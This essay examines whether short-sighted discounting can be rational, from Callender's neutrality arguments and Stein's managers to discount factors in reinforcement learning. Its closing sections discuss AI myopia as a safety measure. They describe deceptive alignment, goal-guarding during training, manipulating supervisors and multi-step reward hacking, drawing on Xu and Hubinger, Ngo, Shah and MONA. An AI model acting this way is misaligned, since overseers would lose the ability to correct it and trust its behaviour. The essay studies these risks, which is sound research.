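Callender argues convincingly against inferring irrationality from a curved discount function. His argument covers people who face uncertain risks, forecast distant events badly, or have changing tastes. It is a weaker defense of an agent that has none of these reasons and still weights rewards by 1/(1 + t), with t always measured from the present. The shortage of clever traders makes exploitation less likely, but the woman with the gutters ended up with a result she would have rejected from the start,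 without any trader involved. Callender accepts that in some short-term cases, such as setting an alarm for work, a person's values and circumstances are stable enough for constant discounting to be the right standard.

### Deriving constant discounting from neutrality

In a later paper, Callender looks for a basis for exponential discounting that doesn't depend on exploitation. Callender (2023), in *Temporal Neutrality Implies Exponential Temporal Discounting*, distinguishes two kinds of neutrality:

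- **Tensed neutrality:** it should not matter where an outcome lies in relation to the present. Callender takes this to imply time consistency, because the agent's ranking of two dated rewards should stay the same as the present moves towards them.
- **Tenseless neutrality:** it should not matter on which calendar date an outcome falls. This implies time invariance.

By Halevy's result, the two together imply stationarity. Adding the usual axioms for a well-behaved ranking of dated rewards then gives D(t) = δ^t.

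"Neutrality" in this derivation applies to how an agent ranks dated outcomes, not to how much weight it gives them. The exponential discounter with a δ of 0.5 counts as neutral because it ranks the 100 above the next day's 150 whatever the date and however far off it is. Sidgwick and Rawls would not call this agent neutral, because it gives each day half the weight of the day before, and they wanted equal benefits at different times to have equal weight. Callender acknowledges that ruling out discounting altogether requires a stricter principle, under which the delay between two outcomes doesn't matter either.

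The derivation is valid, but it does little to justify impatient exponential discounting. The main reason to think that the position of the present should not affect a ranking is that nearness to the present has no importance in itself. Someone who accepts this reason should also object to a δ of 0.5, which doubles a reward's weight with each day it comes nearer, because only a δ of 1 gives nearness no weight at all.

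Callender doubts both premises. Changing tastes again count against time consistency, while anniversaries, wars and financial crises count against time invariance. He prefers a reply from the philosopher Katie Steele, who would treat the importance of particular dates as part of the utility of what happens on them, as Strotz did with his birthday champagne. The real worry that remains is changes of mind caused only by a reward getting closer.

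### Which short-sighted objectives are consistent?

Strotz's result rules out non-constant discounting only when the weights depend on distance from the present. More generally, an agent's plans hold as long as the relative weight of any two dates stays the same. In *Is Discounting for Tense Rational?*, Callender describes someone who discounts at 5 per cent a year in the 2030s and 10 per cent in the 2040s. She can carry out her plans without changing her mind if she attaches these rates to the dates themselves, but she may change her mind if she applies them to the next decade and the one after, always counted from the current day.

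The same difference matters for an objective with a cut-off. Suppose an agent gives full weight to today and tomorrow and none to any later day. The day before the 100 is due, it prefers the 100 because the 150 lies beyond its cut-off. A day later, both rewards count in full, so it waits for the 150. The agent fails the consistency test because it becomes more patient, and a trader could charge it for swapping tickets on both days.

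An agent that counts rewards equally on every day up to 31 December, and ignores any that come later, is consistent over time. All year it prefers a reward of 100 on 31 December to one of 150 on 1 January, and when 31 December comes it still takes the 100. It would become inconsistent if somebody gave it a new deadline each January, because it would then want goods that it had been willing to give away in December.

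An agent with a δ of 0, which cares only about the present, is a borderline case. It never reverses a definite preference, because it has none about the future. But it is indifferent between the 100 and the 150 until the 100 falls due, then prefers the 100. Under Halevy's definition, this shift from indifference to preference is a failure of time consistency. The agent is also willing to give away tomorrow's 100 for nothing. Any δ above 0, however small, removes both problems, since the agent then ranks the two rewards the same way at every distance and refuses to give either away.

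A hyperbolic discounter could become consistent by adopting a δ of 0.9 and always waiting for the 150, or a δ of 0.5 and always taking the 100. With a δ of 0.5, it would give a reward ten days away about a ninetieth of the weight it gave that reward under hyperbolic discounting. Both choices pass the consistency test, so an agent could pass it by becoming much more short-sighted.

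## Can an agent have good reason to adopt a short-sighted objective?

A hyperbolic discounter that wants to stop changing its mind can settle on a discount factor of 0.9 or 0.5, and will be consistent either way. To choose between them, it needs a standard for comparing objectives. That standard can be its current objective or another one, such as getting as much as possible over its whole life.

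### Judging an objective by its own standard

Suppose an agent can choose what its successor, the same agent one day later, will value. An exponential discounter with a δ of 0.5 gives today, tomorrow and the day after weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, so the day after tomorrow counts half as much as tomorrow. The next day, its successor gives the two remaining days weights of 1 and 0.5. The ratio is still a half, so the successor will choose as the agent wants it to, and the agent has no reason to change what its successor values.

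The same is true of any other constant rate. Suppose the discounter, with its δ of 0.7, will have to choose tomorrow between 10 units at once and 16 units two periods later. Today it values the 10 at 7 and the 16 at about 5.5. Judging by its own objective, it would therefore give up as much as 1.5 units today to avoid being made patient overnight. An agent with a δ of 1, facing the same choice, would give up as much as 6 units to avoid becoming like the discounter.

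The hyperbolic discounter, with weights of 1, 1/2 and 1/3, does not approve of its successor's objective. Today the agent gives the day after tomorrow two-thirds of tomorrow's weight, but tomorrow its successor will give that day only half. The successor may therefore refuse to wait when the agent wants it to. The agent would prefer a successor that kept counting days from today, with weights of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. Nine days from now, that successor would give the next day ten-elevenths of the current day's weight. If the agent could fix its future objective now, it would make itself steadily more patient.

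An agent with a δ of 0 gives no weight to anything its successor will do or receive, so it is indifferent to which objective its successor has. It would let anyone change its values in any direction in return for a tiny reward today.

The self-endorsement test therefore rules out some objectives, but every constant δ above 0 passes it. We would expect this from Strotz's theorem, since an agent that never wants to overrule its later choices has no reason to replace the agent that will make them. The test gives no reason to prefer a δ of 0.99 to one of 0.7, or the reverse.

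### Making oneself irrational

A patient agent might still want a short-sighted objective as a means. Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* that it can be rational to make oneself irrational, using a case from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe. The police are on their way but will arrive too late. The man takes a drug that briefly makes him thoroughly irrational. He tells the robber to go ahead, and means it. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber's best option is to leave before the police come.

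Short-sightedness can protect someone in the same way. Suppose a patient woman has 10 units now and will receive 16 more in two periods. A blackmailer threatens to destroy the 16 unless she gives him the 10, and she pays because 16 is more than 10. The discounter would refuse, since it values the 16 at only 7.84. If the blackmailer can tell whom he is facing, and making threats costs him something, he will leave a discounter alone. If the woman could visibly become a discounter before he arrived, she would keep all 26 units instead of 16.

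As a discounter, she would also take 10 units over 16 whenever she had that choice, losing 6 each time. After two such choices, she would have lost more than the blackmailer would have taken, so she should want the effect to wear off quickly, as the drug does.

Parfit thought the man had good reason to take the drug, but that his later behaviour was still irrational. The philosopher David Gauthier disagreed about cases of this general kind, arguing that if it is rational to acquire a disposition, it is rational to act on it. Suppose the blackmailer misjudges the woman and threatens her anyway, and she refuses, losing 16 units to keep 10. On Parfit's view, she was right to become someone who would refuse, but the refusal is irrational, whereas on Gauthier's view the refusal can be rational too. Both can agree that her reason for changing came from the patient objective she started with.

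### Paying to care more about the future

People who try to change their own time preference usually want to become more patient. *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (Becker and Mulligan, 1997) models a consumer who works to reduce the discount on future utility, for example through education.

Suppose a woman expects 100 units next period and gives them a weight of 0.5. A course that costs her 10 units now would raise the weight to 0.7. The value she places on her future would rise from 50 to 70, which is more than the course costs, so she takes it. If she expected only 40 units, the value would rise from 20 to 28, and she would not take the course. People who expect more from the future therefore have more reason to become patient, and a high risk of death weakens that reason. Becker and Mulligan also analyse addiction and uncertainty, and claim that most of the evidence on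 saving and inequality is consistent with their approach.

On this account, some short-sightedness remains when the drawbacks of becoming more patient would outweigh the benefits. But the calculation uses two different standards, weighting the future at 0.5 without the course and at 0.7 with it. By her original weight, the woman who takes the course gets 50 − 10 = 40, which is worse than doing nothing, unless the course also changes what she does. By a fully patient standard, she also loses 10 units for no gain. The higher number could reflect a real benefit if she enjoys looking forward to things. Otherwise, the course is worth taking only if it leads her to make better choices, and judging which choices are better again requires a standard.

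Noor and Takeoka (2026), in *Constrained Optimal Discounting*, consider a different price, the mental effort of imagining oneself in the future. Their agent picks the weight D(t) for each later reward to maximise

D(t) × u_t − cost of D(t)

where the cost rises ever more steeply with the weight, and caring about a more distant date takes more effort. The agent then compares plans using the weights it has picked. Suppose the cost of giving a weight D to a reward two periods away is 12D². For a reward of 16, the best weight is 16/24, or about 0.67. The 16 is then worth 10.7, so the agent waits for it rather than take 10 now. If both rewards are half as large, the best weight is only 0.33. The later 8 is worth 2.7, and the agent takes the 5. People in experiments are more patient about large sums than small ones, and this model gives one explanation.

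The agent may also have a limited total amount of effort to spend. In an example from Noor and Takeoka, it prefers $300 in two periods to $100 now. If both options gain an extra $200 in one period, the agent may switch to the option with the $100, because thinking about the $200 uses effort it would otherwise spend on the $300. The limit also makes the young less patient, since they have more future periods to divide their effort among.

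Short-sightedness here has a cognitive cause, but it is not a failure of foresight. The agent is certain of the $300, but Noor and Takeoka describe it as having difficulty caring about the future. A limit on mental resources can therefore shape an agent's objective as well as its planning, and giving such an agent more resources would change what it values. But in a three-period version of the model, an agent that foresees its own changes of mind may save less when its mental resources grow, because the extra resources can make those changes larger.

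### Managers who cannot afford patience

Other people's expectations can make short-sighted behaviour worthwhile even for someone who wants good long-term results. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) models managers who care about both long-run earnings and today's share price, perhaps because they will sell some shares or fear a takeover.

Investors see a company's earnings but not every decision behind them. A manager can raise this year's earnings by secretly borrowing from next year's, for example by spending less on looking after customers. If shareholders require a return of r, the first pound borrowed costs 1 + r pounds next year, and each further pound costs more. The company is therefore worth most when the manager borrows nothing.

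Investors use current earnings to forecast later ones. Let α be the weight that current earnings carry in their forecast, and let π be the fraction of his shares that the manager will sell this year. An extra pound of earnings raises the value of the shares by α/r pounds, because investors expect part of the increase to last for ever. The manager keeps borrowing until the cost next year of the last pound reaches

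(1 + r)/(1 − π) × (1 + πα/r)

If r is 10 per cent, π is 5 per cent and α is 0.2, this comes to 1.27. The manager gives up £1.27 next year to gain the last £1 this year. He also turns down hidden investments that return less than 27 per cent, although shareholders would gain from any that returned more than 10 per cent.

This doesn't fool investors, who know how much a manager in his position will borrow and adjust the reported earnings accordingly. But he still has reason to borrow. If he stopped, his reported earnings would fall, investors would still make the adjustment, and the shares would sell for less than they were worth. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best move leaves both worse off.

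The economist Michael Jensen argued that managers who care about share prices will not be short-sighted, noting that share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investments. Stein replied that this would happen in his model too, since a project that has cleared a 27 per cent hurdle is better news than one that has cleared a 10 per cent hurdle. He also cited a survey of about 500 large American and Japanese companies, in which American executives ranked a rising share price second among nine objectives and Japanese executives ranked it last. The difference fits his model, but direct tests are hard because the two countries' companies differ in many other ways and the investments managers are most likely to sacrifice don't appear in accounts.

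Given what investors expect, the manager has a good reason to act short-sightedly, but this is a poor reason to adopt a short-sighted objective. Unlike in the blackmail case, it is better here to be visibly patient than visibly short-sighted. If shareholders could publicly commit him to keeping all his shares, π would be 0 and he would stop borrowing. Investors would then stop making the adjustment, and the company would be worth more.

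### Planning with faulty estimates

The strongest case for adopting a short-sighted objective as a means is one in which the agent acts alone. Suppose a patient agent can take 10 units now or follow one of ten paths, each with a reward two periods away. It has to estimate these rewards, and each estimate is equally likely to be 4 units too high or 4 too low. It treats its estimates as correct and chooses the option that looks best. The table shows how much it receives on average when it plans with different discount factors.

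| Discount factor used for planning | All ten paths give 8 | One path gives 16 and nine give 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 12.8 |
| 0.8 | 10.0 | 13.0 |
| 0.7 | 10.0 | 10.0 |

With a factor of 1, the agent almost always finds some path that seems to give 12, follows it and gets 8. A factor of 0.8 shrinks an estimate of 12 to 7.7, so the agent takes the 10 instead. It shrinks an estimate of 20 only to 12.8, so the agent still pursues the 16 when that path looks its best. With a factor of 0.7, the agent never pursues the 16. Rewards in the table count in full whenever they arrive, so even an agent that cares equally about all times does best here by planning as if later rewards mattered less.

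Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015) proved a general result of this kind in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*. They consider an agent that estimates from past observations where each action is likely to lead, then follows the plan, or policy, that would be best if those estimates were right. The agent plans with one discount factor, the guidance factor γ, but its results are judged with another, the fixed evaluation factor γ_eval. The planning loss is how much worse the agent's policy does than the best possible policy in the real environment, judged with γ_eval and measured from the starting point where the difference is largest.

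If no reward is negative or larger than R, then with probability at least 1 − p the planning loss is no more than

R(γ_eval − γ)/((1 − γ_eval)(1 − γ)) + 2R/(1 − γ)² × √(ln(2SAN/p)/2n)

Here S is the number of situations the agent can be in, A is the number of actions, and n is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each situation. N is the number of policies that could be best when planning with γ, given the rewards.

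The first term is the loss from neglecting later rewards. It is zero when γ equals γ_eval and grows as γ falls. The second term is the loss from errors in the estimates. It grows as γ rises, partly because errors add up over more steps. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) gives a simpler bound on this effect, in which the error in a policy's estimated value is at most the average error per step divided by 1 − γ. Dividing by 1 − γ multiplies the average error by 10 when γ is 0.9 and by 100 when it is 0.99.

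The other reason is that N grows with γ. An agent with a γ of 0 takes the largest immediate reward, so it has only one possible policy unless there are ties. Jiang and colleagues proved that raising γ never removes a policy from the set of policies that could be best, and that in nearly all cases the set eventually contains at least A^(S−2) policies. With ten situations (S) and two actions (A), it grows from 1 to at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. This increases the risk of what statisticians call overfitting, because the more policies an agent considers, the more likely one of them is to look good by luck, as happened with the ten paths.

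More observations reduce the loss from errors but not the loss from neglect, so the γ that minimises the bound rises as n increases. But the bound is very loose. With ten situations, two actions, 20 observations of each action in each situation, γ and γ_eval both at 0.99 and p at 0.05, it exceeds 11,000R, although no policy can lose more than 100R. The agent would need roughly a quarter of a million observations of each action in each situation before the bound fell below 100R. The bound shows why lowering γ reduces the loss from errors and increases the loss from neglect, but not how far an agent should lower γ.

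### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues therefore ran simulations in 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with ten situations and two actions, and set γ_eval at 0.99. For each environment, they drew 1,000 datasets at each of several sizes, from 5 to 50 short runs of random actions. The agent planned from each dataset with values of γ between 0 and 0.99.

With little data, the loss was lowest at intermediate values of γ and high at both ends of the range. The best γ, averaged over the environments, rose with the amount of data but stayed well below 0.99 even with the largest datasets. It also rose with the amount of data in almost every individual environment.

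The researchers found the same pattern in a program that had an accurate model but too little time to search it. They had it sample 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures before each move and varied how many steps ahead the samples went. For each number of samples, an intermediate depth earned the most, and looking further ahead than that made the program's choices worse. The best depth increased with the number of samples.

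An agent could use a far-sighted standard, γ_eval, to choose a short-sighted objective for itself. Jiang and colleagues split the data into three parts, planned with two of them and tested the policy on the third, judging it by γ_eval. They repeated this with the parts exchanged and picked the guidance factor γ that did best. At every sample size, this gave losses close to those of the best fixed γ for that size, whereas each fixed γ they tried did badly at some size.

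### How well the result has held up

Later researchers have found similar trade-offs. Jiang and colleagues left open whether the number of possible best policies grows gradually with γ or jumps. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports that it grows gradually, which makes the discount factor a practical tool for limiting overfitting. In *POMRL* (2022), a planner did better with a higher discount factor when it had more data or gave more weight to correct prior knowledge of its environment.

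The same trade-off appears when programs learn a model of a physical task and use it to plan. *HaM-World* (2026) compared planning horizons on four control tasks without changing the learned model. The best horizon for each task was between 6 and 14 steps. At 20 steps, the program's returns on three tasks were 9 to 86 per cent lower than at its usual horizon, because errors in its predictions built up. The best horizon may also vary with the situation. In *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Xiao, Wu and colleagues let a program plan further ahead where its model was more accurate, and it learned more efficiently.

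Other work explains why a lower discount factor helps. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, studied programs that learn how good each situation is by comparing successive predictions. For several of these methods, lowering the discount factor is equivalent to adding a penalty like those statisticians use to stop a model from fitting noise. The benefit depends on the amount of data and how they are distributed. *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) adds that a lower factor is equivalent to a kind of pessimism, in which the program optimizes its behavior for the worst model in a set of possible ones. This can help even when data are plentiful.

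In these explanations, the lower factor looks like a substitute for something else. The agent with the ten paths needed to stop trusting estimates that looked too good. If it had known how large its errors tended to be, it could have lowered its high estimates directly, as Gabaix and Laibson's agent does, and still valued a guaranteed reward two periods away at its full amount. Discounting instead lowers every later estimate by the same proportion, whether or not it is reliable.

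A lower discount factor can also do harm. When the model is accurate, planning with a smaller factor saves computing time but cannot improve the resulting policy and may make it worse. *Taylor Expansion of Discount Factors* (2021) warns that policies that are best for a small factor can be very poor when judged by a large one. The size of the loss depends on the environment, and Jiang, Singh and Tewari's *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* identifies features of rewards and of the effects of actions that limit it. In some environments, raising the factor above a certain threshold does not change the best policy, so planning with a factor above that threshold causes no loss. *On shallow planning under partial observability* (2024) uses this threshold to derive a bound that takes more account of the environment.

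Heavy discounting also removes the incentive to learn. *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for rho-POMDPs* (2026) compared a program that values information with one that plans only for reward, on two tasks that required several observations before the right choice became clear. With a discount factor of 0.99, the program that valued information succeeded more often, by 7 percentage points on one task and 22 on the other. At 0.9 and 0.95 the advantage disappeared, because the benefit of the observations came too late to carry much weight. An agent with a poor model gains most from a low discount factor, but it also has the most to learn, and the low factor reduces its incentive to learn.

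### A different goal instead of a shorter view

An agent that plans badly might do better with a new goal than with a lower discount factor. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010) argued that a program with limited abilities will often serve its designer better if it pursues a goal other than the designer's own.

In one experiment, a simulated bird looked for worms in a small grid with three dead-end corridors. A worm appeared at the end of one corridor, and when the bird ate it, another appeared at the end of a different corridor. The designer wanted the bird to eat as many worms as possible. Finding the next worm could require planning eight steps ahead, and a bird with a shorter horizon wandered at random whenever the worm was beyond that horizon.

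Sorg and colleagues then gave the bird an extra reward for doing things it had not done recently in the same place, which made it search the corridors systematically. At some horizons, it ate at least as many worms as a bird that had only the designer's goal but planned two steps further ahead. The extra reward made no difference to a bird that didn't plan at all, or to one that planned eight steps ahead. The researchers conjecture that an agent without limits never needs a goal different from its designer's.

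The effect was larger when the bird could plan as far ahead as it liked but could not see a worm until reaching it. The table shows how many worms each kind of bird ate per million steps.

| Bird | Worms per million steps |
|---|---|
| Has only the designer's goal | About 9 |
| Moves at random | 6,000 |
| Has the best combination of rewards found | 74,500 |
| Remembers where it has looked and plans accordingly | 115,300 |

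Agents that pursued the designer's goal directly did much worse than agents that pursued nothing. In the best combination of rewards, novelty counted for nearly seven times as much as eating.

These birds planned only a short way ahead, but their objectives were not short-sighted. The extra reward gave them something nearby to aim for that usually led to worms, much as someone who enjoys each day of study can become a surgeon without planning to. An agent with a short planning horizon may therefore have good reason to change what it values, but no reason to value the future less. Finding the right goal is difficult. Sorg and colleagues did it by simulating many candidates in the environment beforehand. A follow-up, *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, introduced a way to adjust a program's rewards while it runs.

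### When impatience makes it rational to stop thinking

In these examples, limited reasoning gives an agent a reason to adopt a different objective. Fortnow and Santhanam (2009), in *Bounding Rationality by Discounting Time*, showed that an agent's objective can also give it a reason to limit its reasoning. Their agents can compute anything a computer can, but each step of computing reduces their payoff by a fixed proportion.

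They apply this to a game in which Alice sends Bob a whole number and Bob tries to find its prime factors. If he succeeds, he gets 2 and Alice gets 1. If he fails or gives up, he gets 1 and Alice gets 2. Standard game theory predicts that Bob will always win, because every number has prime factors and a perfectly rational player can find them. But nobody knows a fast way to factor very large numbers.

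Suppose each step reduces Bob's remaining payoff by a millionth. If he gives up at once, he gets 1. If he factors the number after t steps, he gets 2 × 0.999999^t, which falls below 1 after about 693,000 steps. If the task takes five million steps, success is worth less than 0.02, so he should give up immediately.

Fortnow and Santhanam proved that if factoring is hard on average, there is an equilibrium in which Alice sends a long random number and Bob stops without trying to factor it. If factoring is easy, Bob wins in every equilibrium. Both results are for the limit in which the discount per step approaches zero, as it would with ever faster computers. The proofs also require that Bob's patience and equipment are not out of all proportion to Alice's. When factoring is hard, there is also an equilibrium in which Bob wins, but Alice moves first, so Fortnow and Santhanam expect her to steer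 the game towards the equilibrium she prefers.

Bob stops reasoning because of what he values, not because anyone imposes a limit on him. An observer who saw him give up might mistake his impatience for poor planning. He would reason further if he were more patient, or if he had a faster computer that let him do more steps in the same time.

Impatient players can still spend too long thinking. In another game, two players each name a whole number, and the larger wins a pot of money. Ordinarily this game has no equilibrium, because either player could always have named a larger number. If payoffs are discounted for computing time, it has an equilibrium in which both players spend so long producing enormous numbers that the prize becomes worthless to them.

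Bob need not have a pure time preference either. Fortnow and Santhanam reduce each player's payoff only for that player's own computing time, partly because a player who finishes early can use the time for something else. A patient agent with plenty of other things to do would stop for the same reason as Bob.

### Selection without a chooser

Natural selection may have given people short-sighted objectives without anyone choosing them, as in a model the anthropologist Alan Rogers proposed in 1994. A child carries half of its mother's genes, so for the survival of her genes, a benefit to the child a generation later counts half as much as the same benefit to her now. If a generation is 30 years, that is a discount of a little over 2 per cent a year.

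Population growth can have a similar effect. A population that grows by 1 per cent a year will be about 1.35 times as large after 30 years, so a child born then adds only about three-quarters as much to its parents' share of the population as a child born now. Selection would favour parents who acted as if they discounted later births, whatever they thought about the future.

Singh, Lewis and colleagues, in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, describe this in the same terms as the designer and the bird. They treat evolutionary success as the standard and look for the rewards that lead an agent to meet it across different environments. But evolution has no purposes and doesn't weigh reasons, so it is a designer only by analogy.

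These models may explain why people are impatient, but they don't show that people have good reason to be. A woman who learned that her impatience had helped her ancestors leave more descendants would have a reason to keep it only if she wanted more descendants herself and it still had that effect. Otherwise she could resist it, as she might resist an inherited taste for sugar.

### Is it only a decision rule?

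A sceptic can object that an agent with a patient goal never really adopts a short-sighted objective. The agent with the ten paths lowers its estimates because they are unreliable, but it still wants as much as it can get over time. Its discount factor of 0.8 is a rule for making decisions, like a driver's habit of allowing extra time for traffic.

If an agent's circumstances never change and nobody reacts to it, the distinction has no effect on what it does. The table compares the discounter with a patient agent when their circumstances do change. The patient agent uses a discount factor of 0.7 as a rule because its estimates are usually poor.

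| Change | Patient agent with a rule | Discounter |
|---|---|---|
| It gets proof that the 16 will arrive and is worth 16 | Waits for the 16 | Takes the 10 |
| Its estimates become much more accurate | Raises its discount factor | Keeps its discount factor |
| A blackmailer shows that he can destroy the 16 and demands the 10 | Pays | Refuses |

The sceptic is right about the limited planner. Its reason for using a low discount factor disappears as its estimates improve, and an agent that understands this will raise the factor. Testing policies on spare data does this automatically. Similarly, if Stein's managers no longer had a stake in today's share price, those who cared about long-run earnings would start investing again, while managers who were impatient by nature would not.

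A rule that the woman would set aside under pressure doesn't protect her from the blackmailer, however, because he can explain the threat and wait for her to reconsider. She has to actually come to give the 16 less weight, at least until he has gone. This is why Parfit's man needs a drug and can't simply decide to ignore threats.

A rule can also turn into an objective if nobody keeps checking it. Suppose a programmer sets a discount factor of 0.7 to correct for poor estimates while a program has little data, then leaves the program running for years. Its model becomes accurate, but nothing in its code raises the factor, so it keeps passing up later rewards that it predicts correctly, exactly as the discounter would.

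## What happens when artificial agents are designed to be short-sighted?

Poor estimates are one reason to give a program a low discount factor, but that reason weakens as the estimates improve. Some AI safety researchers have another reason to make programs short-sighted, which grows stronger as programs become more capable. They worry that a capable program could give up reward now to gain influence later. For example, it might behave as its developers wish during training, so that they don't modify it, and then pursue other aims once they deploy it. Researchers call this deceptive alignment.

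An agent that gave no weight to later outcomes would have no motive to follow a plan whose benefits come later, even if it could work out every step. *Open Problems with Myopia* (Xu and Hubinger, 2021) describes such an agent as having a "time discount rate of zero". In economics, that phrase means that later outcomes count as much as immediate ones, but Xu and Hubinger mean a discount factor of zero, which gives later outcomes no weight.

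The "present" can be longer than one step. Reinforcement-learning programs often train in episodes, such as one game or one day's work, and *Non-myopia stories* (2023) calls a program myopic if its objective covers only the current episode. Such a program can still plan ahead within the episode, so the limit is in its objective rather than its reasoning.

### A button with a delayed cost

Xu and Hubinger illustrate the idea with an agent whose only objective is reward. In each episode, the agent can press a button, which gives +1 reward in that episode and −10 in the next.

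An agent that maximizes only the current episode's reward presses the button, because pressing gives it 1 and not pressing gives it 0. If it presses every time, each episode after the first gives it 1 − 10 = −9, because the previous press subtracts 10. An agent that also counts the next episode's reward, with a discount factor of δ, values pressing at 1 − 10δ, so it doesn't press if δ is above 0.1.

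Xu and Hubinger want agents that reliably press the button, even though pressing it leads to less reward in the long run. An agent that doesn't press it gives up reward now for more reward later, as a deceptive agent would in training.

But an agent may refuse to press even if it cares only about this episode. Suppose it believes that the agent in the previous episode reasoned just as it does. If it presses, the previous agent presumably pressed too, which leaves it with −9. If it refrains, the previous agent presumably refrained too, and it gets 0. Refraining looks better by 9 units. (The post says here that such agents might "press the button", but its argument requires them not to press.)

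The two agents need not be exact copies. If they choose alike with probability p, pressing is worth 1 − 10p and refraining is worth −10(1 − p), so refraining looks better whenever p is above 0.55.

This reasoning has no effect on an agent that counts only what its choice causes, because the previous agent has already chosen and pressing gains 1 unit either way. Xu and Hubinger therefore suggest building agents with a "dumb decision theory" that ignores such links between agents. They doubt that causal reasoning is enough, because an agent using it may find it would earn more by switching to another decision theory.

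Uncertainty about the date can also stop an agent from pressing. In another version, pressing takes 10 units from every agent after the thousandth step, instead of from the next one. An agent that doesn't know which step it has reached, and has a credence of c that it is past the thousandth, values pressing at 1 − 10c, so it refrains if c is above 10 per cent. It still cares only about its own reward now, but it may be one of the agents that lose 10 units. Similarly, an agent that is unsure whether its training has ended might behave deceptively in case it has.

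An agent could also have the short-sighted goal of not pressing the button. Any sequence of actions is consistent with some short-sighted objective, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed with their greedy planner. Xu and Hubinger think training is unlikely to produce such odd goals, but accept that short-sightedness alone does not guarantee safety.

### Short-sighted training and short-sighted aims

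The button example assumes that the agent's objective matches what its training rewards. Developers of neural networks can choose the rewards, but they can't write the network's objective directly. Researchers therefore distinguish myopic training, which gives feedback only on the next step, from myopic cognition, in which the system's own objective covers only near outcomes.

A program's aim can differ from the one its rewards were meant to teach, because training may reward the right behaviour done for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) mentions a program that was rewarded for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to run to the right instead of looking for the coin. A program whose rewards never cover more than one day might likewise learn an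 aim that extends further.

*Non-myopia stories* describes several ways a program designed to be short-sighted could come to pursue long-term aims, using an imaginary program that earns a reward each evening for the stamps it collected that day. "Collect stamps" is a simpler aim than "collect stamps until 11:59 pm today", so training may favour the version without a deadline. A program that has learned to imitate people might also pick up their long-term aims.

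Developers may select for long-term aims by accident. Suppose they train 100 copies of the stamp collector and, every 50 days, replace the worst 50 with copies of the best 50. A copy that gives up a few stamps today to get many more next week will tend to survive. In experiments the post cites, Krueger and colleagues found that adding this kind of selection sometimes made programs act for the sake of later episodes. One type of program did so without the added selection.

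More speculatively, a program might develop the goal of collecting only blue stamps. If it cares only about today, it ignores the other colours and earns less reward, so training changes that goal. If it also cares about the distant future, it may collect every colour for now so that training doesn't change its goal. It then earns more reward each day, so daily rewards could strengthen its concern for the future.

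Training discourages some far-sighted behaviour. An agent loses 1 unit in an episode each time it refuses to press the button, so feedback on the episode should teach it to press. That feedback stops when training ends. Short episodes are also less reassuring if developers use them to teach long-term planning. Joe Carlsmith argues in his report *Scheming AIs* that such training makes aims that extend beyond the episode more likely, and that long episodes do too.

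### Ngo's objections and Shah's reply

The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training would make programs much harder to train without making them clearly safer. The developers of AlphaGo, a program that plays go, needed only a rule for deciding who had won. To train it myopically, a supervisor would have had to score each move immediately for its effect on the rest of the game. Ngo thought this would have delayed AlphaGo by years or decades.

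A choice between 10 units now and 16 in two periods illustrates his argument about safety. An agent with a δ of 0 takes the 10. But it waits if a supervisor immediately awards it 10 points for taking the 10 and 16 for waiting. A fully patient agent that receives only the real rewards also waits. Both agents do best if they can work out what waiting leads to, so either kind of training may encourage long-term planning.

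Ngo showed that any scores of this kind can also be turned into ordinary rewards. If M is the supervisor's score for an action, an agent with a discount factor of γ makes the same choices when its reward is

R = M − γ × (the highest M available at the next step)

When γ is 1, the agent earns 16 − 16 = 0 for the first period of waiting, 0 for the second, and 16 for collecting the reward at the end. These are the patient agent's original rewards.

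Ngo also doubted that myopic training would protect supervisors from manipulation. Suppose a program writes a bestselling novel one paragraph at a time and plans to fill it with propaganda in favour of AI. To score the first paragraph, the supervisor has to predict the rest of the book, and the predicted propaganda may win the supervisor over. A supervisor who cannot predict the book in that much detail is safe from this, but probably can't judge other complicated plans either. For example, someone supervising the construction of a rocket would need to know months ahead which nuts and bolts it will require.

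Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, agreed that myopic training need not produce short-sighted aims and that it makes supervisors' jobs harder. He still defended it because a reward function with small mistakes can reward disastrous behaviour, while a person who makes small mistakes in approving individual actions probably won't. In a well-known case, a program playing a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person approving each action would not have approved the circling.

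Ngo replied that a supervisor who can recognise a bad action can also give it a low reward in ordinary training. Ngo and Shah disagreed mainly about whether people can judge actions without estimating their consequences. Shah thought that people usually rely on habits and rules of thumb, and that a supervisor with AI assistance could stay ahead of the program. Ngo expected that if a program could come up with new strategies, its supervisors would have to predict outcomes, which would bring back the same problems.

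Ngo's formula proves that an equivalent reward function exists, but not that anyone would think of writing it. Shah's argument is about the mistakes people are likely to make when they write rewards or give approval, so the formula doesn't refute it. Ngo acknowledged that the formula also assumes the program cannot interfere with its own feedback. If it can, an agent with a δ of 0 has no reason to work today on raising tomorrow's score.

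### Replacing foresight with approval

Shah later worked on a training method that puts this idea into practice. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, train a program to maximise the following sum at each step:

immediate reward + approval

MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Later rewards have no effect on the training of earlier actions, so the discount factor γ is 0. The approval is an overseer's estimate of how much an action will help later on, made without seeing what the action leads to.

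The method is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which a program takes several steps to earn a high reward in a way its designers would not want. Farquhar and colleagues write that a program might "know" how to prepare such a hack but would not "care" about the reward it would bring later. The training encourages this indifference, but they accept that a program might acquire other aims and pursue a hack anyway.

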